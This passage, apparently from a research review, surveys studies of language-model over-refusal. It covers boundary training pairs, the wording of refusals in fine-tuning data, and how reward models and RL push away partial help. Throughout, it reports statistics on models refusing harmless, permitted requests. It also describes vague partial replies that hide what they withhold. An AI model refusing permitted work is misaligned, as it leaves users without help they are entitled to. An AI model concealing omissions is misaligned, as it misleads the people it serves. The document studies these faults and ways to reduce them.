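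The training method offers a plausible explanation. The researchers trained the model to imitate the refusals, but on answered examples they penalised it for changing its word predictions, at each point in the reply, from those of the model before this training. When Qwen3-8B wrote the reply, this penalty protects the predictions it uses to answer such a request, whereas with a reply by DeepSeek-R1 it mostly protects predictions along a text that Qwen3-8B would be unlikely to produce. WildGuard had also checked Qwen3-8B's replies but not SafeChain's, so the improvement could come partly from better screening. López-Ávila and colleagues say that their builds aren't matched closely enough to separate these two effects.

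Adding answered examples also undid much of the apparent safety gain. At epoch 12, the model trained on Graft refusals and SafeChain replies gave unsafe replies 18.5% of the time on the general harm benchmarks, while the model trained only on Escalate refusals did so about 0.2% of the time. The second model's near-zero rate therefore came largely from a habit of refusing rather than an ability to recognise harm outside politics.

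### Boundary pairs

To teach the model which requests it should answer, López-Ávila and colleagues built boundary pairs from their harmful requests. The two requests in each pair share a topic but differ in what the user wants. In one pair about Australia's 2020 refugee policy, the answerable request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in implementing it. The other asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. The generator aimed for clear cases 40% of the time, borderline cases 40% of the time, and a mixture the remaining 20%.

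The researchers then added the answerable halves of 4,986 such pairs to the single-shot data. They tested the model on 1,539 new pairs, made from requests produced by an earlier version of their pipeline. At epoch 4, the model's refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on answerable requests and from 91.88% to 87.72% on harmful ones. This means it refused about 443 fewer answerable requests and answered about 64 more harmful ones.

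Suppose a change makes a model answer one more harmful request for every seven harmless ones it stops refusing. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Many developers would accept it for political advocacy, but a developer might reject it for weapons.

The improvement was much larger than the differences between random seeds, and it also appeared in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In a matched comparison at epoch 12 using Graft data, a rebuilt set of answerable halves cut wrongful refusals from 53.0% to 4.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to 28.7% in the second model. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 2.8 and 4.3 points, respectively. The second model still refused more than a quarter of the answerable requests, so the right training examples don't guarantee that every model learns equally well to tell answerable requests from harmful ones.

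Boundary examples barely changed over-refusal on topics outside politics. In the same comparison, Qwen3-8B's over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%, and the second model's rose from 18.0% to 19.2%. The examples taught the models to distinguish political questions from political advocacy, but not to recognize other harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process.

None of these results measure partial help, because WildGuard recorded only whether each reply was a refusal. WildGuard also screened the training data, so its mistakes could affect both what Qwen3-8B learned and how well it scored. The researchers built similar data about religion but tested their models only on politics.

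### Which borderline examples to add

Meta was already using borderline prompts when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. Its teams collected harmful prompts and closely related borderline ones that the model should answer, then tuned the ratio between the two. They used a higher share of borderline prompts in the more challenging risk areas and included both kinds in supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

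The best mixture depended on the size of the model. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe, and larger models were better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones. A ratio that works for one model may therefore cause over-refusal or unsafe answers in another. Meta measured how often its models broke the safety policy and how often they refused harmless prompts, so its results also leave out partial help.

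Even a very small set of borderline examples can reduce over-refusal if it is well matched to what triggers refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes features of harmful training requests that a model may learn to treat as reasons to refuse, builds harmless requests around them, and trains on these together with the harmful data. Using 248 of these examples reduced over-refusal more than using about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Models trained with Alpaca as the only harmless data still over-refused heavily.

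A model may refuse harmless requests because it has learned a shortcut. If a word like "attack" appears in the training data only in requests paired with refusals, the model can do well by refusing whenever it sees the word. Adding a few answered requests that contain the word makes this shortcut fail, whereas thousands of answered requests about recipes and grammar do nothing to correct it.

López-Ávila and colleagues tested the same idea with 11,955 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about shooting in competitive games or about morphine in academic chemistry. Adding these to refusal data lowered over-refusal on XSTest, where boundary pairs had made no difference. The paper is inconsistent about whether they made harmful replies more or less common. A developer evidently has to know which kind of request a model wrongly refuses before choosing examples to fix the problem.

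### Borderline requests with partial answers

A model is more likely to learn partial help if its borderline training examples contain it. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of about 16,000 prompts that look harmful but have a safe interpretation, roughly 15,000 of them paired with replies for training. Each reply acknowledges that the request can be read in more than one way, answers the safe reading in detail, explains any concern about the unsafe one and ends with a short note of caution.

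One example prompt asks which secret ingredients food companies put in chocolate spread to make children dependent on it. The reply lists common ingredients and explains why sugar and fat together are so appealing. It then calls deliberate manipulation a serious allegation and suggests checking labels or asking a dietitian.

The method for choosing prompts is almost the reverse of a consensus filter. One model wrote candidate prompts and revised them to look more dangerous while staying harmless, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of four other models refused. For the 1,100 test prompts, they also asked people whether a safe answer with clarifications would be more useful than a plain refusal, and kept only those where people said yes. The test set therefore consists of cases where something like partial help is appropriate.

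Replies fall into three classes: direct refusal, full compliance and "safe partial compliance" (answering only in a safe context while withholding harmful information). A model judge labeled the replies, and its labels matched the majority label from nine human annotators on 92.5% of 500 replies.

However, the middle class also includes replies that give no partial help. In one example from the judge's instructions, a user asks how to bomb a concert, and the reply offers general advice on concert safety and tells the user to seek help. This reply is labelled safe partial compliance, although it answers no part of the question. It would probably be a full refusal with alternatives under Röttger and colleagues' definitions.

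Before training on the new data, the researchers tested 29 existing models. They report how often each model complied and how often it gave either a full or a safe partial answer. The gap between the two rates approximates the share of partial answers. The gap was about 30 to 40 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-4 models and under 15 for GPT-4o, which mostly either complied or refused. It was about 12 points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 18 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

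These shares are higher than most from other test sets, as one would expect when the prompts suit partial answers and the definition is broad. They also vary a lot between developers.

To test the training data, Zhang, Xu and colleagues started from base models that had received no safety training. They fine-tuned each one on 12,000 general examples, either alone or with 1,300 examples from *FalseReject*. The general examples came from Tulu 3, a broad instruction dataset, or from OpenThoughts, a set of worked reasoning. The results for Llama-3-8B are typical:

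| Training data | Harmful prompts (StrongREJECT) refused or partly answered | Harmless test prompts fully or partly answered |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 99.4% | 57.4% |
| Tulu 3 and *FalseReject* | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 38.3% | 97.3% |
| OpenThoughts and *FalseReject* | 100% | 100% |

Adding the same kind of new examples to each of the two general datasets corrected opposite faults. Trained on Tulu 3 alone, the model refused 42.6% of the harmless test prompts, while trained on OpenThoughts alone, it rarely refused harmless prompts but complied fully with most harmful ones. The improvement partly carried over to prompts from another source. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the new examples raised the Tulu 3 model's rate of full or partial answers from 44.6% to 64.7%.

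The results for the trained models don't show how much of this improvement is partial help, because they group partial answers with full answers on harmless prompts and with refusals on harmful prompts. The share of direct refusals on the harmless test set fell by about 41 points, but partial answers, full answers or a mix of both could have replaced them. Partial answers probably rose a lot, since every added example has the same hedged structure.

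Another possibility is that the model learned to hedge everywhere. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to every sensitive prompt would score 100% in both columns of the table, even if many harmless prompts deserved a full answer and many harmful ones a refusal. The last row fits that pattern as well as it fits good judgement. Reporting the three classes separately would distinguish the two explanations.

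The experiment also changes two things, because it adds both borderline prompts and a new form of reply. Training on the same 1,300 prompts with ordinary full answers would separate their effects. If the model then stopped refusing harmless prompts but still never gave partial help, that would mean restoring borderline requests corrects which requests a model refuses, but a model learns to give partial help only when its training data includes partial replies.

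## Changing only the wording of refusals in training data

Zhang, Xu and colleagues changed the requests and the replies together. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the requests in their safety data fixed and changed only how the replies declined. None of the replies gave a partial answer.

The study used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training or RL stage, to train four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) on 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and 256 safety examples.

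To build the variants, the researchers had a larger model rewrite each safety reply into a standard form, with a stock refusal statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" followed by a rationale of at least two sentences. Most of the original replies already had this form. The researchers then moved the statement to the middle or the end, deleted one of the two parts, or changed how directly the rationale refers to the request. For a request about making counterfeit money, the generic rationale is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal, while the specific one is that counterfeiting money is illegal.

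The table shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts two of the models answered after each kind of training. It also shows how often they complied with harmful prompts from two test sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, in that order.

| Safety replies in training | Llama, safe prompts | Mistral, safe prompts | Llama, harmful prompts | Mistral, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first, then rationale | 39% | 49% | 2%, 2% | 1%, 0% |
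| Statement in the middle | 58% | 57% | 3%, 3% | 3%, 2% |
| Statement last | 60% | 60% | 2%, 4% | 3%, 2% |
| Statement alone | 48% | 56% | 3%, 2% | 5%, 1% |
| Rationale alone | 71% | 75% | 2%, 6% | 4%, 6% |
| Generic rationale | 66% | 69% | 3%, 2% | 4%, 3% |
| Rationale naming the act | 80% | 83% | 4%, 5% | 6%, 8% |

Moving the apology from the start of the reply to the end raised Llama's compliance with safe prompts from 39% to 60%. Deleting the apology raised compliance to 71%, and naming the requested act in the rationale raised it to 80%.

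Kim and Kim don't report how much results vary between training runs. López-Ávila and colleagues found that XSTest results varied by up to eight points between random seeds, so the difference between putting the statement in the middle of the reply and putting it at the end means little. But the gap between putting the statement first and leaving it out is 24 to 32 points in all four models, which is too large and too consistent to be chance.

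The models became only slightly less safe. Of these two models, Mistral had the largest increase in compliance with harmful prompts, from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct, when the rationale named the act. When GPT-5.1 replaced the usual judge, compliance after rationale-only training was within three percentage points of compliance after statement-first training for every model, and sometimes lower. Models trained with only rationales also resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) about as well as those given statement-first training.

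Reply length doesn't explain the difference either. Statements alone averaged 89 characters and full rationales averaged 361, so Kim and Kim also trained on only the first sentence of each rationale, which averaged 98 characters. Llama then answered 74% of the safe prompts, slightly more than with full rationales.

### More safety examples

The safety data came from an earlier SFT experiment. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 hostile questions that people had written to test a chatbot, turned them into instructions and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies, most of them refusals. They then fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general examples plus 100 to 2,000 of these safety examples.

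Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the models much less harmful. With 2,000 examples, which made up only 9% of the training data, LLaMA-7B gave overly cautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data had too few harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the later results with borderline examples fit this explanation.

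Adding safety examples adds harmful requests and stock refusals at the same time, so this experiment can't show which of them caused the over-refusal. Kim and Kim varied the number of safety examples separately for each kind of reply. These are Llama's rates of compliance with XSTest's safe prompts:

| Safety examples | Statement alone | Statement first, then rationale | Rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
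| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

In Llama, training on eight times as many examples with statements alone cut compliance by two-thirds. Compliance barely changed with rationales alone, even though harmful requests made up two-thirds of the data by the end, so the wording of the refusals mattered far more than their number for this model. The results were less clear for the other models. Under rationale-only training, Qwen's compliance fell from 65% to 54% and Gemma's from 68% to 60%, so the number of safety examples also has some effect.

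### Why a stock opening causes over-refusal

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers a general reason why refusals spread to harmless requests.

That 2026 paper attributes it to a model processing toxic prompts and prompts that only sound toxic in similar ways, so that training it to refuse toxic prompts also changes how it answers the others. This similarity doesn't explain why the wording of the refusal matters.

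Kim and Kim's explanation is that stock refusals teach the model to react to surface cues. They describe a prompt $x$ as carrying two signals,

$$\phi(x) = \phi_{sem}(x) + \phi_{surf}(x),$$

where the first is what the user means and the second is surface wording, such as the word "shoot". The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and they don't measure the two terms. In harmful training requests, the two signals usually point the same way, so a model can take the familiar shortcut of refusing at a risky word. A fixed apology makes this easier, because the model can produce it by reacting to "shoot" alone, even when someone wants to shoot a photo. A rationale that names the act is harder to predict without taking in what the request is about.

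They tested this first by looking at how certain the model is of its opening word. The measure is entropy,

$$H_1 = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the reply starts with word or word fragment $v$. A value near zero means the model is almost certain how to begin. On harmful prompts, Llama's average was 0.04 after statement-first training and 1.11 after rationale-only training. On XSTest's safe prompts it was 0.25 and 0.84. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because training on replies with the same opening makes the first word predictable whether the model reacts to surface cues or to meaning.

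The second test blanked out one word of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the entropy changed. The researchers then categorized by hand the most influential word in each of 79 safe prompts. After rationale-only training, 78 of the 79 words were meaningful parts of the request. After statement-first training, only 7 were, while 48 were risky-sounding words and 24 carried little meaning. The categories leave room for judgement, because a word can fit more than one. In a question about killing a Python process, for example, "kill" sounds risky and is also central to the meaning.

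A third experiment is more convincing because it manipulated the cue directly. Kim and Kim made five versions of the rationale-only data, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, they added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 replies whose request contained that word. If the model associates the statement with the word, it should refuse more harmless requests containing that word than before, and about as many containing the other four.

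Llama's results mostly fit this pattern. Averaged over the five versions, compliance fell by about 14 points on harmless requests with the targeted word and by 2 or 3 points on the rest. But compliance on "money" requests fell from 60% to 42% in all four versions that targeted a different word, and to 36% in the version that targeted "money", so most of that drop was not caused by targeting the word. Each figure is based on 50 requests, so the six-point fall for "kill" amounts to three replies. In Gemma and Qwen, the drops spread more widely to other words. Stock statements seem to make the model refuse more requests that contain particular words, and also to make it somewhat more cautious in general.

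### A fixed opening without a refusal

Another result suggests that repeating the same phrase matters more than whether the phrase is a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale in the training data, Llama's compliance with safe prompts fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with the apology. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, this model told the user to call a plumber, while the rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty.

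The neutral phrase accounts for 27 of the 32 points (about 84%) that Llama lost when its training replies opened with a refusal. The share is 70% to 80% for Mistral and Gemma but only about 40% for Qwen. A likely reason for the phrase's effect is that it appears in training only before a warning, and a model tends to continue a reply the way it began.

Repeating the same refusal statement in training data appears to be only part of the problem, because varying the wording doesn't fully fix it. Kim and Kim replaced the stock statement with 15 different ones, some formal, some sympathetic. Compliance rose from 39% to 55% for Llama and from 49% to 63% for Mistral, about half the gain from removing the statement. It rose slightly for Qwen and stayed at 44% for Gemma, so a developer who only rewords the statement may see no benefit.

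Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, found that safety data is more repetitive than general instruction data, scoring 0.048 compared with 0.205 on an index of variety in two-word sequences. They also found that fine-tuning on repetitive safety data often leads to over-refusal.

The wording of refusals can affect how often a model answers safe prompts even without training. Kim and Kim put a few example exchanges, three of them about safety, in the prompt of an untuned Llama base model. The model answered 81% of the safe prompts when the safety examples gave only rationales and 52% when they opened with a refusal. Part of the effect must therefore come from the base model's existing tendency to copy the pattern of earlier replies.

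### Reasoning before the refusal

A developer who wants to keep explicit refusals can add reasoning before them. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 1,800 general examples and 200 safety examples. The safety replies were ordinary refusals in the baseline. In the other versions, each refusal came after a short reflection on the request, written by either the base model itself or GPT-4.

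Over-refusal fell in all 15 models, and on XSTest GPT-4's reflections always reduced it more than the models' own reflections did. Llama-2-70B answered 64% of XSTest's safe prompts after ordinary refusal training, 92% after training with its own reflections and 96% with GPT-4's. The smallest gain from GPT-4's reflections was two points, for a model that already answered 89%. GPT-4's reflections raised compliance with harmful prompts by at most three points.

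In a further test on Llama-2-7B, Si and colleagues raised the share of safety replies that contained a reflection from zero to 100% in steps of ten points, and over-refusal fell as the share rose. At 50%, the model gave a muddled answer to a question about killing a Python process, first advising against it and then suggesting restarting the computer. A grader might well label that reply partial, although the question needed a full answer.

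The reflection gives the model some reasoning to build on and also moves the apology away from the start of the reply. Kim and Kim's result for moving the statement to the end suggests that moving the apology would help even without the reasoning. Evidence on reasoning by itself is mixed. When Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts without changing the training data, over-refusal hardly changed. When Si and colleagues asked finished chat models to explain the question before answering it, compliance with safe prompts rose from 52% to 68% for one Gemma model and from 84% to 94% for Llama-2-7B. The two studies used different instructions and different models, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

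After ordinary refusal training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 78% of the safe prompts in Si and colleagues' study but 39% in Kim and Kim's. Safety examples made up 10% of the training data in the first study and 20% in the second, and the graders also differed. The effect went in the same direction in both studies, but its size depends heavily on the setup.

### What SFT can cause on its own

A model can learn to refuse bluntly without reward training. None of these three studies used a reward model in training, so a badly calibrated one can't have directly caused the over-refusal. Removing borderline requests can't explain Kim and Kim's result either, because every version of their data contains the same requests.

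This doesn't rule out filtering or reward models as causes in finished products, where several causes may act together. A consensus filter could add to the wording problem by keeping stock refusals and dropping more varied replies. Wording may also have affected the experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues, whose Graft method paired dropped requests with refusals general enough to fit almost any request. There is no direct evidence for either possibility.

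Reward training may also have contributed indirectly. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the original safety replies, and OpenAI had trained that model with human feedback. The experiments show that supervised fine-tuning can pass a stock refusal style on to a new model and make it over-refuse, but they don't show where the style came from.

Kim and Kim's grading makes the size of the effect uncertain. On harmless prompts, their judge counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it goes on to answer. One such reply, to a question about shooting a goal in football, apologises for having no physical abilities and then gives tips. On harmful prompts, the judge has different instructions and counts any attempt to answer as compliance, even with disclaimers.

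The strict rule penalises the habit that statement-first training teaches, so some of the 61% of safe prompts that Llama "refused" may have received an apology followed by a usable answer. The researchers compared the judge with human raters only on replies from the rationale-only Llama model. For those replies, compliance on XSTest was 71% under the strict judge, 74% according to humans and 81% under the lenient instructions. They report no such comparison for models trained on statements, and GPT-5.1 followed the same strict rules. The "Thank you for asking!" result shows that grading can't fully explain the findings, because that phrase is neither a refusal nor a disclaimer.

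The main results come from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the gap also appeared at 2 billion and 72 billion. Llama-3.1-70B answered 50% of the safe prompts after statement-first training and 75% after rationale-only training. The tiny training set is a bigger limitation than model size. Meta's own finished version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the safe prompts under the same strict grading while complying with only 4% to 7% of harmful ones, so the 39% figure is a poor guide to how often a released model over-refuses.

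None of these studies measured partial help, which is their main gap as evidence about all-or-nothing refusal. Kim and Kim's strict judge puts a partial answer in the same class as a flat refusal, and XSTest's safe prompts call for full answers. The studies' training replies contained no partial help either. When asked how to blow up a house, the rationale-only model warns that this is illegal and dangerous and suggests professional help for problems with the home. The reply never says "I can't", but it gives the user none of the information requested. Removing the apology made the models better at choosing which requests to answer, but it did not teach them to answer part of a request.

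## How reward models score partial help

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused to answer controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers who compared the assistant's replies, because they rewarded evasiveness when a request was harmful.

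Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. When workers judge harmlessness alone, an evasive reply is likely to score well. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. For later evaluations, they told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They say that without this instruction, the harmlessness scores of an assistant trained only to be helpful and one also trained to be harmless would have been further apart.

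This is a developer's diagnosis of an early assistant, and it concerns evasiveness rather than partial help. Anthropic's remedy was an assistant that always explains its objections. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the revised reply says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The reply explains the refusal but answers no part of the request. The early evidence suggests that raters' instructions affect how a model declines, but it doesn't show how raters or reward models would score partial help.

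### How a small gap in scores removes partial help

A reward model doesn't have to be badly wrong to make partial help disappear. RL training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model that came out of SFT. Write $\pi_{ref}(y|x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives reply $y$ to request $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reply's score. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

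$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives the solution

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{ref}(y|x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

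where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

Suppose that after SFT a model refuses the question about keyless cars 40% of the time, gives partial help 20% of the time and answers in full 40% of the time. The reward model scores these replies 1.0, 0.7 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Refusal has a weight of $0.4 \times e^{10}$, or about 8,811, partial help has a weight of $0.2 \times e^{7}$, or about 219, and a full answer has a weight of 0.4. After ideal training, the model refuses 97.6% of the time and gives partial help 2.4% of the time. If the reward model had scored partial help 1.3, the model would give partial help 91% of the time.

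A reward gap of 0.3 between partial help and refusal is small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means a rater prefers the refusal with probability $\sigma(0.3)$, or about 57%. Raters who are close to evenly split could therefore produce a model that refuses 40 times as often as it gives partial help, up from twice as often before RL.

The size of the effect depends on the score gap divided by $\beta$. With the same scores and a $\beta$ of 1, partial help would have a 21% share of the probability. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring reply approaches 100%.

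The formula can also produce a sharp refusal threshold. In this example, as requests get riskier, the score of a full answer falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the score of a refusal rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The reference shares and $\beta$ are unchanged. The last three columns show how often the trained model gives partial help, depending on how the reward model scores it.

| Full answer's score | Refusal's score | Partial help scored 0.3 | Partial help scored 0.5 | Partial help scored 0.7 |
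|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1% | 6% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2% | 14% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2% | 14% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1% | 6% | 33% |

When partial help scores 0.3, it never makes up more than about 3% of replies. As requests get riskier, the model switches abruptly from full answers to refusals, which rise from 2% of replies on the safest request to 97% on the riskiest.

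If partial help scores 0.5 on every request, halfway between the other two scores, its share never rises above the original 20%, and it falls below that as soon as either alternative scores higher. Partial help can become common only if the reward model scores it highest on at least some requests.

Real training differs from the formula in several ways. The example gives every reply of one kind the same score, but a good partial answer might score well above a poor one, so the model might keep giving good partial answers. Training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution. Because the same weights handle every request, changes learned on one topic also spread to others.

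The most important difference between actual training and the formula is in how they treat rare replies. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a reply with zero probability stays at zero. If SFT had left partial help at 0.1% and refusal at 40%, even a score of 1.3 would raise partial help only to about 5%. Actual training would probably do worse, because it can reinforce only the replies it samples. If the model wrote 16 replies to the request, there would be about a 1.6% chance that at least one offered partial help. Bai and colleagues mention this kind of exploration problem as one reason for a supervised stage before RL.

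Filtering can therefore affect what the reward model scores. If a filter removes partial replies from the SFT data, the model produces fewer of them when reward training starts, so even a well-calibrated reward model may rarely have one to score.

### Rules that never rank partial help first

A developer can also deliberately write a reward that scores partial help below the alternatives. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method OpenAI developed because raters with vague instructions fall back on their own biases. In one experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

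The method breaks a policy into simple statements about a reply, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user or complies with the request. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for reply $c$ to prompt $p$ is

$$R_{tot}(p,c) = R_{rm}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i \phi_i(p,c),$$

where $R_{rm}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are mostly the grader's probabilities and the $w_i$ are weights fitted so that better replies get higher totals.

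Mu and colleagues illustrate the rules with a simplified ranking. If the policy requires a flat refusal, any reply that complies is "unacceptable", the lowest of three tiers. A reply complies if it responds to "at least some part or aspect of the request", so a careful partial answer falls into the bottom tier along with full instructions. If the policy requires compliance, a reply that complies but isn't complete and accurate is "less good". Partial help never ranks first under either rule, and in the table above it disappears when that is the case.

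The full rules also include a third type of reply, a "soft refusal", which for self-harm means acknowledging the user's distress while declining to describe methods. Ranking partial compliance last is reasonable when the whole request is dangerous, since half the steps for making a weapon are still harmful. It causes trouble when a policy requires a flat refusal for a request that has a harmless part.

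The method did make models better at choosing when to refuse. They scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for models trained on human safety ratings. Like the over-refusal rate, this score doesn't show whether a model gives partial help.

### What users liked and what reward models scored highly

Zheng and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on how reward models score partial replies. They compared how people rate different ways of declining, how often language models use them, and how reward models score them.

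For the first part, 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot replies, giving 3,840 ratings. The questions themselves were neutral, but the researchers gave each participant a benign or malicious reason for asking. Someone who asked how companies prevent network intrusions, for example, played either an IT specialist or a hacker looking for ways around the defences.

GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question in advance: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and a full answer. Half the participants got full answers in the benign role and refusals in the malicious one, and the other half got the reverse. The table shows how much each way of declining changed the average rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

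| Reply | Helpful | Satisfied | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did on every measure. Adding up the coefficients of a second regression shows that it lowered helpfulness ratings by 1.6 points in the benign role and 1.9 in the malicious one, compared with a full answer to a benign user. A flat refusal lowered them by about 4 points in both roles. Zheng and colleagues conclude that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but these totals show at most a small difference.

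Participants liked full answers best even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, so people's ratings reflect their experience of an answer rather than its safety.

The researchers then gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, 45 harmless-looking questions and 440 harmful-looking ones. They asked each question with no stated motive, with a benign one and with a malicious one. GPT-4o sorted the replies into the five types. The models responded differently when told the motive, but when it was malicious, partial compliance was the strategy they used least.

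The researchers scored the five types of reply with five open reward models, chosen from a public leaderboard, and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance was often the lowest-ranked way of declining, and several models ranked a flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. The reward models also disagreed, with two of the five ranking a full answer first on harmful-looking requests regardless of the motive.

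However, when a harmless-looking question came with a benign motive, the reward models gave higher scores to full answers and partial compliance. They scored the two kinds of outright refusal higher only when the motive became malicious. Their low scores for partial replies therefore depend partly on the user's stated motive. If that motive is to recover someone else's deleted messages and expose private conversations, a reward model that ranks a refusal above a vague answer isn't obviously miscalibrated.

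### Low scores for vagueness or for partial help

Zheng and colleagues argue that reward models undervalue partial compliance and that this partly explains why language models rarely use it. The claim about reward models is hard to assess because, by their definition, partial replies are vague and never include an acknowledgment that anything was withheld. For example, one sample reply is that certain processes typically involve several chemical reactions at varying temperatures, with outcomes that depend on the environment.

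A reward model could give this reply a low score because it says almost nothing, or because it hides that it leaves information out. Neither reason would apply to the partial reply in the car example, which gives concrete advice and states what it leaves out. The study didn't score any replies of that kind.

The same definition limits what the user study can show. Its 20 questions include "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and few if any have a part that a safe reply must leave out. Participants tolerated vague answers to harmless questions better than refusals, but the study does not establish whether they would like an honest partial answer to a mixed request at least as much.

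Many participants seem not to have noticed that partial compliance withheld information. They rated it at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason, although the reply was written to hide what it left out. Partial compliance may therefore be popular partly because it hides the omission, and a reply that admitted to leaving something out might frustrate people more. A developer who trained a model on these ratings alone could teach it to withhold information without saying so.

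There is even less evidence that low scores explain why models rarely give partial replies. The researchers used the reward models only to score finished replies, not to train a language model. There is also no evidence that the five open reward models were used to train GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reward models and language models could instead share a bias because both learned from similar preference data.

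The scores also don't measure how strong the training pressure would be, because the researchers standardised them within each reward model, and the effect in the formula depends on the original gap divided by $\beta$. If partial compliance ranks below refusal, training would push towards refusal, but the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the share of partial compliance would fall from 20% to 15% or to 2%.

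### When reward models favour compliance

A more recent study appears to point the other way. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that reward models tend to favour replies that comply, even partially. They trained their own reward models on two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM. PRISM contains 57,900 comparisons that people from many countries made between chatbot replies.

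To separate what a reward model memorises from what it generalises, the researchers trained 25 versions of the same model for each dataset, each on data from a different selection of users. Each comparison was in the training data of 20 versions and absent from the other five. The researchers measured memorisation as the difference between the probability that versions trained on a comparison gave to the person's preferred reply and the probability that the other versions gave it.

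A second, smaller model then predicted these three quantities from features of the replies, such as length, politeness and compliance, and the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed. A positive number in the first two columns of the table means that the reward model agreed with the human choice more readily when the preferred reply had the feature and the rejected one didn't. The numbers are slopes rather than percentages, so only their signs and relative sizes matter. These are the results for PRISM:

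| Feature of the reply | Comparison in training data | Comparison not in training data | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | +0.14 | +0.39 | −0.25 |
| Full compliance | +0.18 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| Disclaimer | −0.12 | −0.21 | +0.11 |
| Non-compliance | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

The slope for partial compliance is larger on comparisons that weren't in the reward models' training data. Without a memorised human choice, the models' scores depended more on whether a reply complied. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise naturally to compliant replies but have to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal.

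The positive slope doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues, because "partial compliance" means something different here. The label comes from the rules that Mu and colleagues wrote, and it appears to correspond to their test of whether a reply responds to at least some part of the request, which a complete answer also passes. The slope would then mean that a reply that answers something scores higher than one that answers nothing. Zheng and colleagues compared a vague answer with a well-written refusal.

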